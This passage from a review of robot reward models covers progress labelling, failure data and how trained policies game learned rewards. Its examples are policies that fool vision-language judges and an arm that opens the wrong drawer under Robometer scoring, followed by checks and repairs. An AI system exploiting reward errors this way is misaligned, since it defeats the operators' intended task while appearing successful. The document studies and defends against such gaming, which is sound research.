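Marking the real boundaries between stages removes much of the error. If each of the three predicates completes a stage, both videos get a label of 1/3 when the apple goes in. STDR and the model of Tan and colleagues do something like this, but they still label progress within a stage by elapsed time, so the label rises steadily while a robot spends ten seconds fumbling with the fridge handle.

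Labeling progress by elapsed time is harmful when the data includes failed attempts. If a loaf falls on the floor, the label keeps rising, and a model trained on it learns to reward the drop.

### Failures and recoveries as training data

A simple way to create examples of falling progress is to play parts of successful demonstrations backwards. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, does this, and STDR borrows the method. But a reversed video of a robot putting bread in the fridge shows the robot neatly taking the bread out, not dropping it.

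In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) produce physical failures in a simulator. They turn off collision avoidance to make the arm hit things, shift the target of a grasp to make it miss, and twist the gripper during transport to make it drop the object. A rule gives every frame a score, which rises until the failure and then decays, or climbs again if the robot recovers. The training set has about 27,000 episodes. Leaving out the failures raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131. However, only 255 of the 12,481 episodes from the failure generator are labelled as recoveries.

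On a real arm, Fang and colleagues added this score to a penalty of 1 at every unfinished step:

r = −1 + score

As in LAGEA, an unfinished step can never earn more than zero, so the robot gains nothing by hovering. After 10 to 20 practice attempts, success at stacking cups was 80%, compared with 60% without the score, and success at putting a ball in a basket was 70%, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

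Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use failures that happened on real robots. Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains when a loaf is on the floor, but it is clearly less than when the robot was holding it. Nie and colleagues therefore label only the order. For an event in which the robot loses progress and then recovers it, training adds this penalty:

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

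Here p is the predicted progress during the setback, and m is a margin. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop, 0.65 with the loaf on the floor and 0.62 once the robot is holding it again. With a margin of 0.05, the penalty is (0.65 − 0.60 + 0.05)² = 0.01. It falls to zero if the model instead predicts 0.55 while the loaf is on the floor. Similar rules cover stalls and losses from which the robot never recovers. Successful attempts without such events still get elapsed-time labels.

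The model needs both elapsed-time labels and ordering rules. On held-out attempts, a model further trained only on the ordering rules satisfied 58.9% of them, more than any other version, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was practically zero. With both types of label, the model satisfied 54.5% of the rules and its predictions varied by 0.51. This version still helped policies learn, although it got the order wrong in nearly half of the comparisons. On four long LIBERO tasks, success averaged 36.7% over the course of training, compared with 19.6% for elapsed-time labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole attempts, instead of between moments within one, gave 19.4%.

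Nie and colleagues then compared rewards on all 40 LIBERO tasks. Each policy kept the simulator's success reward, and the learned models added potential-based shaping.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Robo-Dopamine (Tan and colleagues) | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Robometer, another general reward model | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
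| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 62.5% |

On two of the four groups, the two older models did no better than the success reward alone, so adding a progress score doesn't always help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Robo-Dopamine, which adapted to each task from one demonstration, while Event2Reward and Robometer had about twenty attempts per task.

On real robots, with 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward averaged 60.0% on three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for success-only rewards and 37.8% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, the averages were 90.0%, 66.7% and 81.7%, respectively. A person took about a minute per task to mark the events in five imperfect attempts.

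### Resetting one subtask without losing the others

An ordering label doesn't determine how far the score should fall. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use a rule for this. The score is again (k + p) / K, but a failure resets only p, the progress within the current subtask. Annotators mark where subtasks end and where the robot does badly or loses progress, and a program converts these marks into scores. Smooth work raises the score twenty times as fast as clumsy work. Marking took annotators 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 when they assigned the scores themselves.

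In one recording, a robot building a toy aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. The screw slips after 8.3 seconds. For the next 19 seconds, the robot fetches a drill, brings it to the empty hole and puts it back. It then picks up the screw again and inserts it at 37.2 seconds.

| Moment | Grana's label for the insertion | Whole task | Elapsed-time label for the insertion |
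|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the slip | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Just before it recovers the screw | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Screw inserted | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |

The elapsed-time label would have rewarded the detour with the drill. Grana's rule can also be wrong, because it assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. If the robot knocked off a wing while picking up the screw, the label would still include credit for attaching the wing.

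Cao and colleagues used Grana's scores to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate. Actions that clearly raised progress got full weight, and those that lowered it got none. In one round, all twelve new training attempts succeeded, so a success reward couldn't have separated their good actions from their bad ones. The weighted policies completed 9 of 12 trials on one assembly task and 8 of 12 on another, compared with 6 and 5 for plain imitation. The samples are small, but weighting also did better on both tasks in an earlier round.

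Grana can use images from later in a recording, which makes setbacks easier to judge, but those images aren't available while the robot is still acting. A large general model could also score subtasks without special training. Cao and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra, which took 42 seconds per judgement and would have cost about $38 for an attempt of under six minutes. Their own model took 0.16 seconds per judgement.

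### Progress that the current image cannot show

A robot that closes an empty drawer ends up with the same view as one that has put something inside. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore give their reward model a memory of the whole attempt. They also train it on demonstrations with two sections swapped, such as opening the drawer, closing it, and only then placing the object. They label these demonstrations zero from the first misplaced section onwards.

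They tested the reward on 18 long simulated tasks that the reward model hadn't trained on. Policies started from 20 demonstrations of each task and then practised:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| Success-only reward | 6.8% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR without swapped sections | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |

RoboLongR outperformed ReWiND by 14.2 points on tasks where earlier steps strongly constrain later ones, and by 4.2 points where the order is more flexible. On four real-robot tasks, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 10 for ReWiND. However, the swaps can teach the model to penalise a valid order that the demonstrations didn't use. In the kitchen, it might penalise putting the bread away first.

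RoboLongR uses its score in a riskier way. The policy receives the full score as reward at every step, success ends the attempt, and there is no bonus for finishing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long, high-scoring attempts that never finish. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds a score of 0.8 from step 100 to the limit of 500 receives a total of 78.6, counted from step 100, while one that finishes in the next 20 steps receives at most 18.2. The policies improved anyway, perhaps because they started from demonstrations that finish the task and had only 200,000 steps to discover that they could score more by not finishing.

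A correction rule offers some protection. When three attempts in a row at the same task fail despite a score above 0.65, training pushes the scores in all three towards zero. The rule would eventually apply to the robot that waits at 0.8, but a robot that waits at 0.6 would never trigger it and would still earn 58.9.

The correction can also penalize useful steps. If the robot puts both foods away in three attempts but never presses the microwave's switch, the correction lowers the score for every step of those attempts, including those that put the food away. The update includes no successful demonstrations, which might have kept those scores up. Even so, success fell from 31.8% to 28.4% when Chen and colleagues removed the correction, so it probably did more good than harm on these tasks.

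## Why can a learned progress score look accurate and still be gamed?

A robot that waits at a score of 0.8 exploits the rule that turns its score into a reward. A robot can also exploit errors in the score itself by finding situations that look like progress on camera but are not.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking up a can, in four simulators and on a real arm. Every policy started by acting at random, and its only reward was a progress score that a vision-language model produced from camera images. The paper compared each policy's *perceived success*, the model's highest progress score during an attempt, with its *true success*, the highest reward it reached by the task's own measure.

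When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025, served as the judge, the trained policies often looked successful to the judge but almost never completed the task. Policies reached a 50% success rate on only 7 of the 40 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Both models tended to mistake a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. When a policy happens to produce such a view, it earns reward, so training makes it produce that view more often.

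SOLE-R1, the group's own model, describes what has changed since the last step before it gives a score. Policies trained on its scores reached 50% success on 24 tasks. In most of its failures, the score instead stayed low and the policy learned little. In a review of 100 attempts across all the models, falsely detecting success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch coming loose.

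*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in more detail, in which a simulated arm had to place a nut on a peg. At every step, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B was given images of the attempt so far and output 1 for done or 0 for not done. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

Their test of this judge on clips from three successful demonstrations suggests a reason. The judge wrongly passed 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but passed only 0.6% of the clips in which it was. Although it was right about nearly 95% of the unfinished clips, an unfinished state was more likely to earn a reward than a finished one. A low error rate gives little protection here, because a policy in training returns to states that earn rewards instead of visiting states at random.

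### The case for testing accuracy first

Researchers usually test a reward model on recorded attempts before they train a robot with it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this test is useful. They trained policies on three simulated tasks with each of several reward models of varying accuracy. The more accurate a model was on attempts it hadn't seen, the more often the resulting policy succeeded, with a correlation of 0.83.

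Their own model, RoboReward, watches a whole attempt and scores it from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team made failures by changing the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, becomes a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. On 2,831 test attempts, the larger version of RoboReward was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The more accurate model was also the better teacher on a real arm, with 20 trials per figure:

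| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with the smaller version of RoboReward. It often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object, a fault that an average error can hide. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with their own model, Robometer.

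Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at each moment. It is also trained to pick the better of two attempts, which lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has labelled with progress. Its training data contains over a million recordings, including videos paired with the instruction for a different task, so that the correct progress is zero.

Liang and colleagues also show that how accurate a progress score looks depends on the measure. One common measure is how closely the score follows elapsed time in a successful video, so a clock would get a perfect correlation of 1. A version of Robometer trained without comparisons reached 0.93, and the full model reached 0.94. Another measure tests whether the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. On this measure, the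 version trained without comparisons scored 0.31 and the full model scored 0.64. The second measure is much more relevant to training, but a model can do well on it and still reward the wrong object.

### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

Robometer has the same fault. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the arm opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task, they count this as a *wrong-object failure*.

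After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each reinforcement learning run then lasted 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task had succeeded, based on eight images and the instruction. In other runs, for comparison, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as recorded by the simulator, divided by 54 mm. This second reward also gives partial credit, but only for opening the correct drawer.

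The table shows how the two rates changed, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, progress at every step | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

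Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five runs with the reward in the first row, and by at most 4.1 points in any run with the reward in the last row. Luo and colleagues then ran each of these two rewards three more times. Across all eight runs per reward, the gap in wrong-object failures was 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

The second row follows the method that Liang and colleagues recommend. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and adds the estimated progress, and the attempt counts as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. The failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, so opening the wrong drawer ended the attempt with a smaller total penalty.

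The policies behaved similarly on a real arm with a matching cabinet. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials of the initial policy and 120 of the policy trained on each reward, without further training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true opening. The success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards could plausibly be anything from 4 to 25 points, so the failure rate is fairly clearly higher with Robometer, but how much higher is uncertain.

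### Why both usual checks pass

Robometer passes both checks that someone training this robot without access to the simulator's record would probably make. It separates successes from failures, and the success rate rises.

Luo and colleagues measured the first with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850. Of the 424 failures, however, only 72 were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and these are easy to tell from a success. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

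0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, so they have a weight of 0.17 in the overall AUROC. Robometer's AUROC on these failures alone was 0.539, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

Luo and colleagues tested what the score responds to by changing the instruction but not the images. When the instruction became "pick up the cup", the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the score depends on the kind of action. But when it became "open the top drawer", those same attempts scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that had opened the top drawer. Robometer can detect that a robot is opening a drawer, but not whether it is the drawer in the instruction.

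The second check passes because the success rate really rises, so the result doesn't contradict the correlation that Lee and colleagues found. Accuracy may well predict how often a policy will succeed, but their test didn't measure what the policy does when it fails. In a house, a robot that used to stop short of the microwave and now heats the wrong food is more of a nuisance, even if it also heats the right food more often.

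### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the initial policy)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed. The number β is called the temperature, and a lower temperature lets the policy move further. The best policy under this objective produces an attempt τ with a probability proportional to

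p₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

Here p₀(τ) is the attempt's probability under the initial policy and r(τ) is its reward. The formula multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The next table applies this to the drawer policy's real starting rates. The scores are invented, every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and β is 0.5.

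| Outcome | Starting rate | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Rate × factor | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 69.7 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 51.7 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 102.5 | 46% |

The wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than success. It only has to score higher than the average attempt, which here gets 0.35. To see why, divide the new rate of an outcome by its old rate:

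e^(score/β) / average of e^(r/β)

When β is large, eˣ is close to 1 + x, and this ratio is close to

1 + (score − average score) / β

The ratio is above 1 exactly when the outcome's score is above average. Robometer's real averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes should therefore have become more common, and they did.

The growth in wrong-object failures comes mostly from attempts that previously failed in other ways. Luo and colleagues tracked this in a second drawer study, with a different layout and initial policy, by rerunning the same test attempts after training. Over five training runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

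Stronger training doesn't solve the problem quickly. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.1 gives 66% successes, 33% wrong drawers and 2% other failures. Successes and wrong drawers both score highly, so successes start to replace wrong drawers only when few other failures are left. At a temperature of 0.05, the robot still opens the wrong drawer 23% of the time.

With real scores, stronger training can also make results worse, because scores vary within each outcome and the highest ones have the most influence. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. In a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into the policy, two runs settled on the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in the first run and from 14 to 53 in the second. Successes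 fell from 12 to 4 in the first and from 10 to 4 in the second, which would at least have warned the people in charge.

The formula only approximates ordinary training. Luo and colleagues applied it to the initial policy's 512 recorded attempts and set β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, and in the eight runs they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. But reweighting can't produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed, and it can overestimate improvement. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the actual gain.

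### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

Comparing a failure's score with the average is the right test only if the failure can replace any other attempt. In a second task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by position, and colour had little effect. Training the arm to reach for one position more often makes it reach for the other less often, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target. The decoy's score then has to be higher than the target's score, rather than the average of all attempts.

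Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube it was. With the target in the first position and a decoy of nearly the same red in the second, correct stacks averaged 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that decoy stacks would become more common in that arrangement. After swapping the two cubes, they found that correct stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so they predicted no increase.

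The third arrangement is a harder test of the rule. The target was in the first position again, but the decoy was nearly red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer could distinguish blue from red and gave blue stacks low scores. Since the policy chooses positions in much the same way with either decoy, the low scores for blue should also make it less likely to choose the nearly red one.

| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
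|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | More | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, with three training runs each. In the last two arrangements, success rose to 88% and 84%. The same reward model, task and training method produced a good or bad policy depending on where the cubes were. Whether a reward model is safe to train on therefore depends on the policy and the scene as well as the model.

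### Checking a reward before training

The rule needs nothing but attempts by the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check:

1. Run the initial policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they can replace.

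In these studies, the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts from video. In videos of the initial policy running on the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

The check gave the right answer in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share the same initial policy. The check can also find only mistakes that someone has thought to label. In the kitchen, a person would have to list the plausible mistakes in advance, such as heating a tomato instead of the apple or leaving the bread on top of the fridge. If the initial policy never makes a particular mistake,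 there are no examples of it to score, even though the policy may learn to make it during training.

### Putting the other objects back

When a reward fails the check, Luo and colleagues propose removing whatever credit the robot earns by moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After an attempt, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight moments shown to Robometer, puts every unnamed object back where it started and renders the image again. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed. Robometer then scores these images with the original instruction.

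This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In the invented example, cutting the wrong drawer's score from 0.65 to 0.15 gives 36% successes, 10% wrong-drawer failures and 54% other failures. The success rate also rises faster than before, because training no longer replaces some of the other failures with wrong-drawer failures.

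The trained policies behaved as predicted. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true reward. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies succeeded about as often as those trained with the original Robometer reward, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2%.

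Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement comes from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm.

The repair works only in a simulator, because nobody can put a real drawer back and photograph the same moment again. It also means the robot isn't penalized for side effects. If it knocks over a glass on its way to the fridge, the new images show the glass standing. Some tasks require moving things that the instruction doesn't mention. A robot that shifts a jar to make room for the bread would get images with the jar and the loaf in the same place, and it's hard to say how a reward model would score those.

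### Other defences

Keeping the trained policy close to the initial one is a common safeguard, and it helped Yu and colleagues' policies avoid tricks that worked only in simulated physics. It is much weaker here because the initial policy already opens the wrong drawer in one in seven attempts. At every checkpoint in the second drawer study, wrong-object failures were more common the further the policy had moved from the initial one, so gentler training only delayed the problem. Luo and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt under both instructions and subtracting the wrong drawer's score from the right drawer's. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, as expected from the test with changed instructions.

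A success classifier made for the one task did work. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies from earlier experiments. In the second drawer study, training on its output raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-object failures nearly unchanged (−1.2). Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit. For a single task, a few hundred labels may therefore be more useful than a general reward model, although each new task needs new labels.

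Demo2Reward, a method by Gumbsch and colleagues, needs far fewer examples. It leaves the judge unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second model sees a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a more precise wording. The method keeps the new wording if it improves the judge's performance on clips from three demonstrations, with avoiding false successes weighted a hundred times as heavily as recognising real ones.

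| Task | Unfinished clips that passed, before and after | Finished clips that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better, even where the judge recognised fewer successes. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 points higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate from training on a true success signal. But the zeros in the table were measured on the same clips that the method used to choose the wording, and those clips all come from successful demonstrations. They show a robot that hasn't finished yet, but never one that has finished the wrong job, so they can't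 be used to check whether the judge would count a task done with the wrong object as a success. The wording can also include incidental details of the demonstrations. One instruction for closing a box required the box to be lifted off the table, which isn't part of the task.

Better training data helps against plain gaming. When Schroeder and colleagues removed the realistic failures from SOLE-R1's training data and kept only expert videos and partly reversed copies of them, policies gamed its score much more often. Detecting wrong-object failures seems to require more specific examples. Robometer's training data included mismatched videos and instructions, and RoboReward's included altered instructions, yet both models confused the drawers. A random mismatch usually involves a different kind of action, which is easy to spot. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action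 on another object in the same scene, but they didn't train a model on such examples.

They also didn't test the defences built into Robo-Dopamine, which averages several estimates of progress, or STDR, which resets progress when images look unfamiliar. Agreement between estimates should help when their errors are independent, such as when the gripper hides the object from one camera. But if every estimate comes from a model that ignores the word "middle", they will all count opening the wrong drawer as progress. Robo-Dopamine may do better here because it also receives a goal image showing the middle drawer open.

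Detecting unfamiliar states should work best against the odd camera views and poses that fooled GPT-5. It should work less well when a robot neatly opens a drawer, because that is familiar to a model trained on a million recordings. A detector trained only on demonstrations of this one task might flag the upper drawer opening further, since no demonstration would show that. But it might also reject a good method that isn't in the demonstrations, such as pushing a can into place when every demonstration shows it being picked up.
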